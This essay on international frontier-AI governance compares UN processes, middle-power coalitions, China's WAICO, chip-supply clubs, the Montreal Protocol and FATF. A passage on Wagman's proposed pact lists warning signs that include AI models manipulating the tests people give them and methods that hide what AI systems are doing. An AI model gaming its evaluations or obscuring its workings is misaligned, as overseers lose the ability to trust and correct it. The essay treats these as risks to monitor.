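3. Designers of the verification system borrow from arms control, so that it can work between rivals with little trust.
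4. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition gains authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. The UN would work on this with regional organisations and independent assessors.

States could take the first three steps without American or Chinese permission, because no state has a veto in the General Assembly. The fourth step is different because the Assembly's resolutions do not generally bind states, and a body that wanted to stop the release of a model built in California would need the United States to enforce its decision.

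Ryan also points to the Biological Weapons Convention, for which states spent about a decade negotiating inspections until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan takes this as a reason to begin designing verification early. It is also a warning about starting with a broad coalition, since one critical state ended the work of many others. Ryan prefers the nuclear precedent, in which treaties and inspections covered rivals as well as friends, although the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the main treaty.

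An open forum has an advantage over an alliance even for people who care only about the frontier, because China can join it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) warns that if the international AI summits relied heavily on the existing network of AI safety institutes, to which China does not belong, China might feel excluded and engage less, and the summits' legitimacy would suffer. A testing norm that did not reach Chinese developers would miss the strongest developers outside the United States.

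### A coalition that middle powers begin

Other proposals would not wait for a UN process. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a coalition of middle powers in a speech at Davos (Internationale Politik Quarterly). *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) describes a campaign by Canadian foreign-policy experts for Canada and the EU to outline a Middle Power Charter at their summit in Montreal. That charter concerns independence and cooperation on technology more than limits on frontier AI.

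The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have published a much more forceful plan. They argue that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence and, acting separately, cannot stop it. Each could only ally with one great power and hope that the winner respected its sovereignty, a gamble they call the "Vassal's Wager". So they propose a binding agreement among middle powers to deter anyone from building superintelligence. Members would accept a verification system like the one Scher and colleagues designed, but the United States and China would not have to join first.

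The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world economic output and world population. A coalition could meet both conditions without either great power. The EU produces roughly 18 per cent of world output at market exchange rates but has under 6 per cent of the world's people, while India has nearly 18 per cent of the people and under 4 per cent of the output. Together they would just qualify. Until the threshold is met, no member has to face the consequences of confronting a great power, so a government can show that it is willing without acting alone.

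Once in force, the agreement would put pressure on outsiders in stages. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of their AI services. If an outsider went on to more dangerous research, members would together impose sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. The plan ties each response to a red line published in advance, so that the outsider would know what to expect and any retaliation would fall on all members. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

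The plan relies on each new member increasing the losses of countries that stay out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a great power gains *V* by racing and loses 1 for each percentage point of world output that belongs to the coalition. If *V* is 25, it does better to join once the coalition has more than 25 per cent of world output. If automated AI research raises *V* to 70, the coalition needs more than 70 per cent. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a coalition without it cannot have more than about 75 per cent, and no embargo would be enough to make it join if its *V* were above 75. Conjecture and ControlAI also expect economic pressure to work early, and think it may fail once a great power believes that total victory is close.

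The members would also have to stay united, though Washington could offer each of them a separate deal or threaten them one at a time. The first version of the plan does not address this, though heavy penalties for members that leave might help. Leicht calls the plan admirably honest about what it would take to change American development, and sees that as the best evidence that middle powers cannot do it. The plan gives members no way to back out gradually and rewards any that defect. The self-defence provision is also dangerous, because a government could mistake ordinary research for the forbidden kind and start the war the agreement was meant to prevent.

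Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a less drastic approach in which middle powers would keep their bargaining strength by building factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, and some would maintain nuclear forces able to survive a first strike. They would use that strength to obtain a guarantee that American superintelligence would refuse to crush them. This would protect them from domination but would do little about accidents.

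### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has created the largest new body of this kind. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Besides China, the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States was not among them. By November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation is not yet fully operational.

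WAICO is independent of the UN but follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its most distinctive feature is its proposed admission rule, under which any sovereign state could join regardless of its values. Clubs such as the G7 ask members to share certain values, usually democracy and human rights.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared that design with fourteen other instruments and institutions. They scored how strongly each one's public documents emphasised several principles, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each principle. They then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety, so a positive result indicates more emphasis on sovereignty and development, and a negative one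 more on rights and safety. They also gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows six of the fifteen.

| Institution | Who can join | Emphasis | Machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | States that share its values | −1.0 | 3 |
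| G7 Hiroshima Process | States that share its values | −1.5 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that share its values | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 5 |

Among the instruments and institutions open to every state, WAICO and a 2023 Chinese declaration scored highest, at +2.0 and +1.5, followed by UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics at +1.0. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, conclude that such breadth leads to thin norms. They scored WAICO before its founding agreement was signed, using statements of intent, which are usually broader than negotiated law. The agreement has since given WAICO a charter and a list of members, so its score for machinery would now be higher.

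WAICO is unusual among broad coalitions because it includes one of the two states that host leading frontier AI developers. China could, in principle, use it to bind its own companies to a testing or reporting norm in front of dozens of other governments, but the published aims don't commit it to do so. They include steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and China says the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and helping poorer countries build their own capacity. Many members may want that, but such work wouldn't show whether China would accept a limit that burdened its developers.

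### The price of a wide membership

A large group can reach agreement by committing to very little. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration of the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* compares the summits to trade shows. It says the New Delhi summit gave campaigners and researchers from poorer countries new ways to take part, but finds that groups other than states and companies still have little power over agendas and outcomes.

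One answer to the charge that broad coalitions produce vague norms is that states do not need identical rules. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) reports an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies over a decade. The bodies had reached similar priorities without a bargain between the great powers, but pursued them by different means. On transparency, for example, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN wants officials to tell people when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on human decision-makers to authorise its use. Turobov expects this kind of convergence to outlast changes of government because it comes from shared problems rather than diplomatic goodwill. However, the shared priorities Turobov lists are matters such as data protection, retraining workers and health, and do not include testing frontier models before release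 or slowing AI research.

Critics also expect broad talks to be slow. WAICO went from proposal to signature in about a year, while the talks on biological weapons inspections failed after ten years. Two cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that what an agreement requires affects its speed at least as much as the number of states that join. A coalition that moves fast by requiring little still has the problem of shallow commitments.

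The hardest objection is that countries without frontier AI cannot check those that have it. Britain's experience partly answers this. The only leading developer based there, Google DeepMind, belongs to the American company Alphabet. Yet Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 drew interest from many other governments, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Britain and Canada agreed in October to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations (UK Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). A group of poorer countries could pool money for a similar institute.

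Britain's testers work by agreement, however, and a developer that disliked the results could decline the next test. Schwab and colleagues found the same weakness across the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings, and four in five of the bodies responsible for AI had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Parliaments could close these gaps without waiting for a treaty. Sharing the means to test also carries a risk, because the knowledge that exposes a dangerous capability can help someone use it. *Voice and Access in AI* therefore pairs wider access for poorer countries with safety assurances that would make frontier countries less inclined to restrict that access.

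### Which leverage anyone has used

Governments have tried using some of the assets that supporters list far more than others. Several of these assets have brought investment or influence, but no restraint from a frontier developer.

| Asset | What states have done | What remains supposition |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a market | The EU has placed legal duties on developers that sell there | Developers would keep to costly duties even if Washington objected |
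| Skill in testing | Britain tests leading models by agreement | A developer would admit testers against its will |
| Hosting talks | India, Britain, South Korea and France have held AI summits | Declarations change what developers do |
| Chip-making | The Netherlands has limited exports to China, in line with American policy | A state would withhold equipment from American companies to win safety rules |
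| Data-centre sites and energy | No known case of a safety condition | Developers would accept one and not build elsewhere |
| Embargo or force | Nothing | The entire coercive part of the Conjecture and ControlAI plan |

The EU has gone furthest, and the dispute is mainly about its experience. Supporters hope for a "Brussels Effect", in which companies follow EU rules everywhere because running two systems costs more than running one. This happened with data protection, when companies rebuilt how they stored and handled data. Schwab and colleagues set out two views on whether it will happen with AI. In the first, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers extra paperwork, so the rule stays in Europe. In the second, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market costs too much, so the code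 becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it. The answer probably varies by norm, because a duty to publish a risk assessment is easy to confine to one market, while a safeguard trained into a model applies wherever that model is used.

Leicht thinks the chance to regulate American technology from abroad has passed in any case. Foreign rules worked best when few politicians were watching and officials could settle the details quietly, and now politicians on both sides of the Atlantic are watching. Leicht expects companies to enlist the American government whenever a European requirement becomes too burdensome, and notes that the EU has already delayed enforcement of its AI Act several times. Trying to impose such rules also does harm, in Leicht's view, because American opponents can dismiss AI safety as a European import and middle-power governments come to suspect that safety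 campaigners put the world's interests ahead of national ones. Leicht thinks the campaigners should instead help these governments defend themselves against misuse and economic decline.

Schwab and colleagues found few binding duties on developers, which supports part of this. Leicht's criticism applies most strongly to the pace norm, because a middle power would have to change what happens inside an American or Chinese laboratory. It applies less to reporting, since governments can require hospitals, banks and power companies on their own territory to report AI incidents without US approval.

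Leicht acknowledges that countries with strong positions in chip-making have leverage over AI development, but calls using it "economically suicidal". Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also advises middle powers against cutting off valuable partnerships, and recommends that they have enough capacity and bargaining power to keep dependence from turning into subordination. Middle powers have recently been just as cautious. Canada has prioritized its own AI capacity, targeted laws and single-issue coalitions over a comprehensive AI law, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. When Britain announced its work with other middle powers, technology minister Liz Kendall said that nobody should see it as weakening the relationship with the United States.

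## The case for a small group designed to grow

Some proposals start with a small group and plan for it to grow. A few willing states set strict rules, give members something outsiders want, put states that stay out at a disadvantage, and admit any state that meets the rules. Supporters hope this will combine strict rules with wide membership, because newcomers cannot negotiate weaker terms.

The five invented states that would accept a pause of at most 12, 9, 6, 3 and 0 months show how this could work. The first two agree on nine months. Suppose a newcomer loses 1 for each month beyond its own limit and gains 2 from access to each existing member's markets and technology. The third state gains 4 and loses 3, so it joins. The fourth then gains 6 and loses 6, which is just enough for it to join. The fifth would gain 8 and lose 9, so it stays out. Four states now pause for nine months, whereas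 requiring all five to consent would have produced no pause. But the fifth state is the one that least wanted a pause, and if it is critical to the norm, the pause still fails. Whether such a club works therefore depends on how large the reward and the penalty are and on who pays for them.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition around the supply of AI chips. Members would share chips and chip-making machines freely with one another and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, including the outside testing Amodei wants governments to require at home for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The plan also includes joint defence with AI, faster shared approval of new medicines, and safeguards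 against using AI for repression.

Amodei would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit less aligned countries that are prepared to meet the standards. Ideally the whole world would join. If it does not, Amodei argues, the coalition would still leave democracies best placed to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes.

The coalition thus has two aims, a common safety standard and an advantage over China, and they conflict over whom to admit. A club formed only for safety would want terms that China could meet. The condition on repression would require the Chinese government to change how it rules, and a supply of chips is unlikely to persuade it to do that. Ryan complains that the plan leaves out places where the risks are, and this applies to China as well as to poorer countries. Amodei also leaves each nation full authority over its own affairs and does not name anyone who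 would decide whether an applicant had met the standards.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had already described a club with more technical conditions. Members of this "Secure Chips Agreement" could export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that an international AI agency had found to be following the agency's safety rules. A state that failed could buy chips again once it fixed the problem. Belfield took the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties may not export nuclear material to states without inspections.

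Belfield gives several reasons why chips suit this purpose. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The agreement would need active help from only five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A register of who owns which chips could start with reports from six companies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot escape the agreement by stockpiling them. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, divide the world into those allowed and those forbidden, and perhaps antagonise China.

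Under current American export controls, China cannot buy the most advanced chips, however well its companies test their models. Belfield's agreement would offer China a way to earn access to them. This matters more than which states join, since a penalty that continues whatever a state does gives it no reason to comply. But Belfield expects the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China.

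### How large a penalty has to be

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) studies the size of the penalty for climate change, which has a similar free-riding problem. It starts with the carbon price a country would set on its own, assuming that damage is proportional to output. A country that counts only its own losses will set a price equal to the worldwide damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide multiplied by its share of world output. If the worldwide damage is $25, a country with a fifth of world output would choose $5. The average price across the world is then the worldwide damage multiplied by the sum of the squared output shares. With actual shares that sum is about 0.12, so the average price is about 12 per cent of the price that would be best for the world.

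Voluntary treaties improve on this only slightly. Each new member raises the carbon price the group should charge, which raises what any member could save by leaving. In a simple model with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable. Ten equal countries would form five pairs, and the price would reach a fifth of the best level. Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox.

The proposed climate club uses a tariff to fix free-riding. Members adopt a minimum carbon price, by tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus considered taxing only the carbon in those imports but found that this would affect too little trade. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates. A small general tariff also improves members' terms of trade, so they gain by imposing it, but most sanctions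 hurt the countries that impose them. European sanctions on Russian energy companies, for example, are likely to raise European energy prices.

In one example, members charge $25 a ton, every high-income country except the United States has joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on non-members | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
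|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 per cent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, joining means spending 11.9 on cutting emissions to avoid 10.7 of damage, while staying out costs only 0.3 and still avoids 7.3. The tariff makes joining the better choice. Most of the gain from joining comes from taxing the countries still outside, and that income disappears as they join, but the tariff still discourages members from leaving. With everyone else inside and a tariff of 2 per cent, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year by leaving.

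Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a 1 per cent tariff brought in nine regions, and a 3 per cent tariff was enough to secure all the available benefits. At $50, a 6 per cent tariff left only two regions outside. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring everyone in. With medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff, and a small club's tariff costs an outsider little. Across the cases with a tariff, Canada joined 88 per cent of the time, China 63 per cent and India 53 per cent.

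The result for high prices is the most relevant to frontier AI. A modest penalty might bring states into a reporting norm, which requires little of them. But a trade penalty of a few per cent would not be enough to bring them into a pace norm, because a government would have to give up something it may regard as decisive for its economy and its army.

The model also leaves out several things that an AI club could not ignore. It assumes that non-members never retaliate, and Nordhaus wants trade law changed to forbid retaliation. Countries can join one club or none, so nobody can set up a rival. Governments care only about national economic welfare. Nordhaus also excludes payments between members, because a group that can divide its gains freely can always split. If three countries share 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any new division can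 be undone the same way.

### How the Montreal Protocol reached every state

The best-known treaty to grow in this way used both trade penalties and payments. The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its main target was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Twenty-four states and the European Economic Community signed on 16 September 1987. The signatories included the United States, Japan and most of western Europe, where companies made most of the world's CFCs, but also Egypt, Ghana, Kenya and Mexico. The Soviet Union signed three months later, but China and India did not sign.

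This was a less exclusive start than Amodei's coalition would have. Any state could join from the first day, and the negotiators worked under the UN's environment programme. The treaty's treatment of states that stayed out made it a club. The negotiators also protected the first members against moving alone, since the treaty could not take effect until at least eleven parties that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it. It took effect in January 1989.

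Parties to the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties from the start of 1990. Later steps banned exports of CFCs to non-parties, and imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The parties considered also banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but decided this was not feasible. A state that had not joined could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits.

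Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India thought this was too little, because they would still have to pay for new technology to repair damage that rich countries had done. The parties met in London in 1990 and created a fund to cover the extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years and would receive another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved about $4 billion in projects.

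The Montreal Protocol's terms became stricter as its membership grew. The original treaty required members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In London the parties agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. In 2009 the protocol became the first UN treaty ratified by every UN member state.

It is hard to tell how much of this growth came from penalties and how much from payments, since the parties hardly had to use the trade restrictions. South Korea exported refrigerators and electronics, so it had a strong reason to fear the restrictions when it joined in 1992. China and India held out until money was available. The threat of restrictions probably mattered most to exporters, and the fund to poor countries with large domestic markets. The economist Scott Barrett's review of treaties, which Nordhaus cites, found that very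 few agreements on global public goods raised countries' efforts much, and that those that did included external penalties.

Compliance also recovered after a serious breach. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. Scientists could detect the breach without inspecting factories because they could measure the gas in the air.

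### The Financial Action Task Force

G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force at their Paris summit in 1989 to fight money laundering. It began with sixteen members, and in 1990 it published forty recommendations, such as making laundering a crime and having banks check who their customers are. After the September 11 attacks it added rules against financing terrorism. It now has about forty members, including China, which joined in 2007. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards without a treaty, most of them through nine regional bodies.

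A team of officials and experts from other countries examines a member country's laws, visits it and drafts a report, which the members then discuss and approve. Since 2013 the reviewers have given separate marks for whether the laws match the recommendations and for whether they work in practice.

Countries that do badly can end up on a public list. In June 2000 FATF named fifteen jurisdictions as uncooperative, including Russia, Israel, Panama and Liechtenstein, and it later added eight more. By 2006 all of them had done enough to come off. Russia became a member in 2003 and Israel in 2018, though the other members suspended Russia in 2023 over its war in Ukraine. FATF now keeps a "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring and a "black list", which in 2025 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

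The body that keeps the list cannot legally impose penalties, but banks do much of the enforcing. They treat customers from listed countries as risky, so they ask more questions, charge more or refuse the business. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its annual output.

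The evidence on whether countries comply in practice is much less encouraging. FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put the forty recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But 97 per cent of the 120 jurisdictions it assessed scored low or moderate for how well their banks and other businesses prevented laundering. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of laundered money.

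The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the rules by posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company without revealing its owner. They sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that create companies for clients, in over 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not require proper identity documents, and in more than a fifth it required none. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. This may be because the havens had faced the lists and the rich countries had not.

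The United States also shows that a club has little power over its most important member. FATF's 2016 review gave the country the lowest mark for knowing who owns American companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the mark in 2024. In March 2025, under a new administration, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from that requirement. No bank will treat all American customers as suspect, so the penalty that worked on Panama would not work on the United States. An AI testing norm that judged countries by their paperwork could spread just as quickly and fail in the same way, with countries that had no AI systems to test getting the best formal scores.

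Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model*, recommends that the G7's Hiroshima process on AI follow FATF's example. Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of FATF's risk group and of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, draws a broader lesson from FATF in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026). Wagman calls on governments to convene people who know how to turn shared risk into binding commitments between parties that do not trust each other.

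Wagman set out in September what such a pact might contain. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, but neither would benefit from losing control of a system that can copy itself or help make a biological weapon. Wagman would therefore not negotiate a permanent speed limit. The two sides would agree in advance on warning signs, such as:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research
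- models becoming better at manipulating the tests that people give them
- sudden progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities
- unusual growth in computing
- methods that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

When the signs showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards were being developed, both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of work. Wagman accepts that verification will be imperfect, and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying makes sense.

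An agreement to slow down only when agreed warning signs appear would require less of rivals than a fixed pause, because neither would have to slow down before then. Most of the signs, however, are visible only inside a company, so each government would have to believe inspectors, or its rival's own reports, about how much research AI was doing there. FATF shows that governments can cooperate without trust, but countries that cheated risked losing access to foreign banks, which nearly every economy needs. An AI pact would need to control something that outsiders want as badly, and chips are the obvious candidate.

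### Whether chips can do the same work

The table compares what each club withholds from outsiders, who pays for it, and how an outsider can get round it.

| Club | What outsiders lose | Cost to members | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate club (a model) | Tariff-free trade with members | None, since members gain | Retaliation, which the model excludes |
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in CFCs and in products containing them | Small | Using substitutes for CFCs |
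| FATF | Easy dealings with foreign banks | Some lost business for banks | Passing laws and not enforcing them |
| Chip coalition | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Lost sales for chip companies | Smuggling, renting computing abroad, making chips at home |

Countries that could no longer buy CFCs under the ozone treaty switched to something else, which protected the ozone layer as the treaty's supporters wanted. A country that cannot buy American chips has a reason to build its own industry, which would leave the coalition with nothing to withhold. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was small and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years or even decades away. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates contradict the first judgment, though the second may still hold for the most advanced chips. Zhang (2026), in *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势*, a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology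 Daily, cites Associated Press reporting from June that export controls were helping Chinese chip firms and weakening Nvidia's position in China. A state newspaper has an interest in making this claim, but Meituan's model, trained only on Chinese chips, is some evidence for it.

Substitutes also made the ozone terms easier to accept. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, supported international limits from 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements. Companies could make refrigerators without CFCs, but a government that expects AI to decide future wars sees no substitute for being near the front. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. Anyone who believes that will sacrifice a great deal to avoid falling behind, and so will an adversary who has read the comparison.

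China's absence also matters more for a chip coalition than it did for the Montreal Protocol. China and India used few CFCs in 1987, and the founders worried mainly about future growth in their use, so the treaty could achieve most of its aims for several years without them. A chip coalition that starts by excluding China cannot test Chinese developers' models or verify how fast they are advancing, and the chips it withholds are the best thing it has to offer in exchange for that access.

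Supporters of denial can reply that the order is deliberate. If controls keep Chinese companies further behind, American companies can slow down for longer without losing their lead, and China may have to ask for terms later. This works only while the lead stays large, and it makes the coalition's safety benefits depend on winning a competition first. It also gives Beijing grounds to suspect that safety is a pretext.

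### Beijing's response and the use of trade pressure

Beijing has said as much about a different text, Amodei's September essay on pacing, which called for coordination with China alongside continued chip controls. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted three Chinese researchers on the same theme. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

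Stan observes that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. Its reaction is therefore weak evidence of how China would answer a formal American offer. The ministry attacked the combination of a shared limit and a one-sided embargo, but did not reject slowing down as such. Amodei's June coalition rests on the same combination, so it would probably get the same response.

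Simon Goldstein and Salib would instead threaten to throttle trade to win a deal that binds both sides. This threat is closer to a club penalty than a standing embargo is, because China could avoid the restrictions by agreeing to the deal.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a pact needed a penalty of more than 2 for racing. A trade threat of that size would restrain China but not the United States, which would still gain 2 by racing, and China would know it. China would need its own threat, and it has one because it dominates the supply of rare earths that advanced industries need. Nordhaus had to assume retaliation away because it would break up a climate club. But when two rivals both need a reason to comply, the ability to retaliate might make a deal stable. However, either side might carry out its threat before there was a deal, which would speed up the search for substitutes on both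 sides.

### The supply-chain pact of November 2026

The closest existing thing to a chip club is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of AI chips and the minerals, factories and energy behind them. It began in December 2025 with the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. It grew quickly. The EU joined on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by that month's summit. Thirty-five economies also signed a looser statement on AI opportunity.

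The initiative grew partly because joining required little. Bean notes complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico. Its members include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so it does not apply Amodei's test of democratic values either.

In August the State Department drafted a letter meant to make membership more meaningful. It warned the 35 signatories that joining China's rival framework would probably exclude them from the American one, according to *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that every country has the right to choose its partners.

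On 15 November ten countries signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Park (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, reports that they promised to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would sign the following week. Only ten of about two dozen members signed at first, as one would expect when terms become stricter. Two of the absentees mattered a great deal, because Taiwan makes the chips and the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

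The declaration does not name China or specify how its members will carry it out. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five planned working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. None is about testing frontier models or reporting incidents. Washington says it intends to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent.

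The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system, starting in Panama, that resembles the tracking Belfield's agreement would need. It would verify cargo cryptographically, use AI to pick out risky shipments and speed up the rest. Faster customs clearance would be a small club benefit for trusted shippers, and officials would get better records of where chips go. China objects to this project too. Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, when asked about it, called for open and inclusive AI development.

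Members could one day make access to the chips conditional on safety, and the shared records would make that condition easier to enforce. Nothing suggests that Washington plans to do this. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg presented Pax Silica as part of a "comprehensive victory" in the AI race, and a government that wants to win that race has little reason to slow its own companies with such a condition.

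Staying out also carries little penalty as long as states can belong to both sides. Zhang cites a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that many middle-sized countries were taking part in several AI governance bodies without choosing between the United States and China.

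## When a norm spreads from a few states to most

Supporters of a broad coalition have to explain why the United States or China would accept a norm that other countries agreed on without them. Their usual answer is a norm cascade. The best-known account, Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), describes a life cycle of emergence, cascade and internalisation, with a tipping point between the first two stages.

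### Who drives each stage

During emergence, a few people with strong convictions, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments to adopt a norm. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led to the founding of what became the Red Cross. Commanders treated captured medics and supplies as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them to treat both as neutral. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work through, and they can rarely force a powerful state to do anything. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" fit this description, although they work for the companies that a pace norm would restrain.

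In a cascade, governments that have already adopted the norm apply much of the pressure on others to join, praising those that do, criticising those that do not, and sometimes adding sanctions or rewards. International organisations and campaigners watch for violations. Governments then join even without pressure at home, because they want to belong, their leaders want others to think well of them, and their citizens judge them partly by their standing abroad.

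At the internalisation stage, people follow the norm out of habit. Few people now argue, for example, about whether women should vote. Professions matter most here, because lawyers, doctors and officials learn the norm in training and apply it without debate.

Finnemore and Sikkink cite research by Sikkink and Margaret Keck, who found that norm campaigns do best when they concern equal legal rights, or bodily harm to vulnerable people where the chain from cause to effect is short. The campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded, while a powerful campaign against alcohol, run by many of the same people, never reached a tipping point. A rule against AI models that produce sexual imagery of children fits this pattern well, but a limit on training does not, because the harm it guards against has mostly not happened yet and the chain from a training run to a victim is long.

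### Where the one-third figure comes from

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. They rely on two cases. It took from the Seneca Falls convention in 1848 until 1930 for twenty states, about a third of those that then existed, to adopt women's suffrage. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930, every country that gave women the vote did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some did so without it. The landmine ban had the support of about 60 states in May 1997, again close to a third, and 124 states signed it that December.

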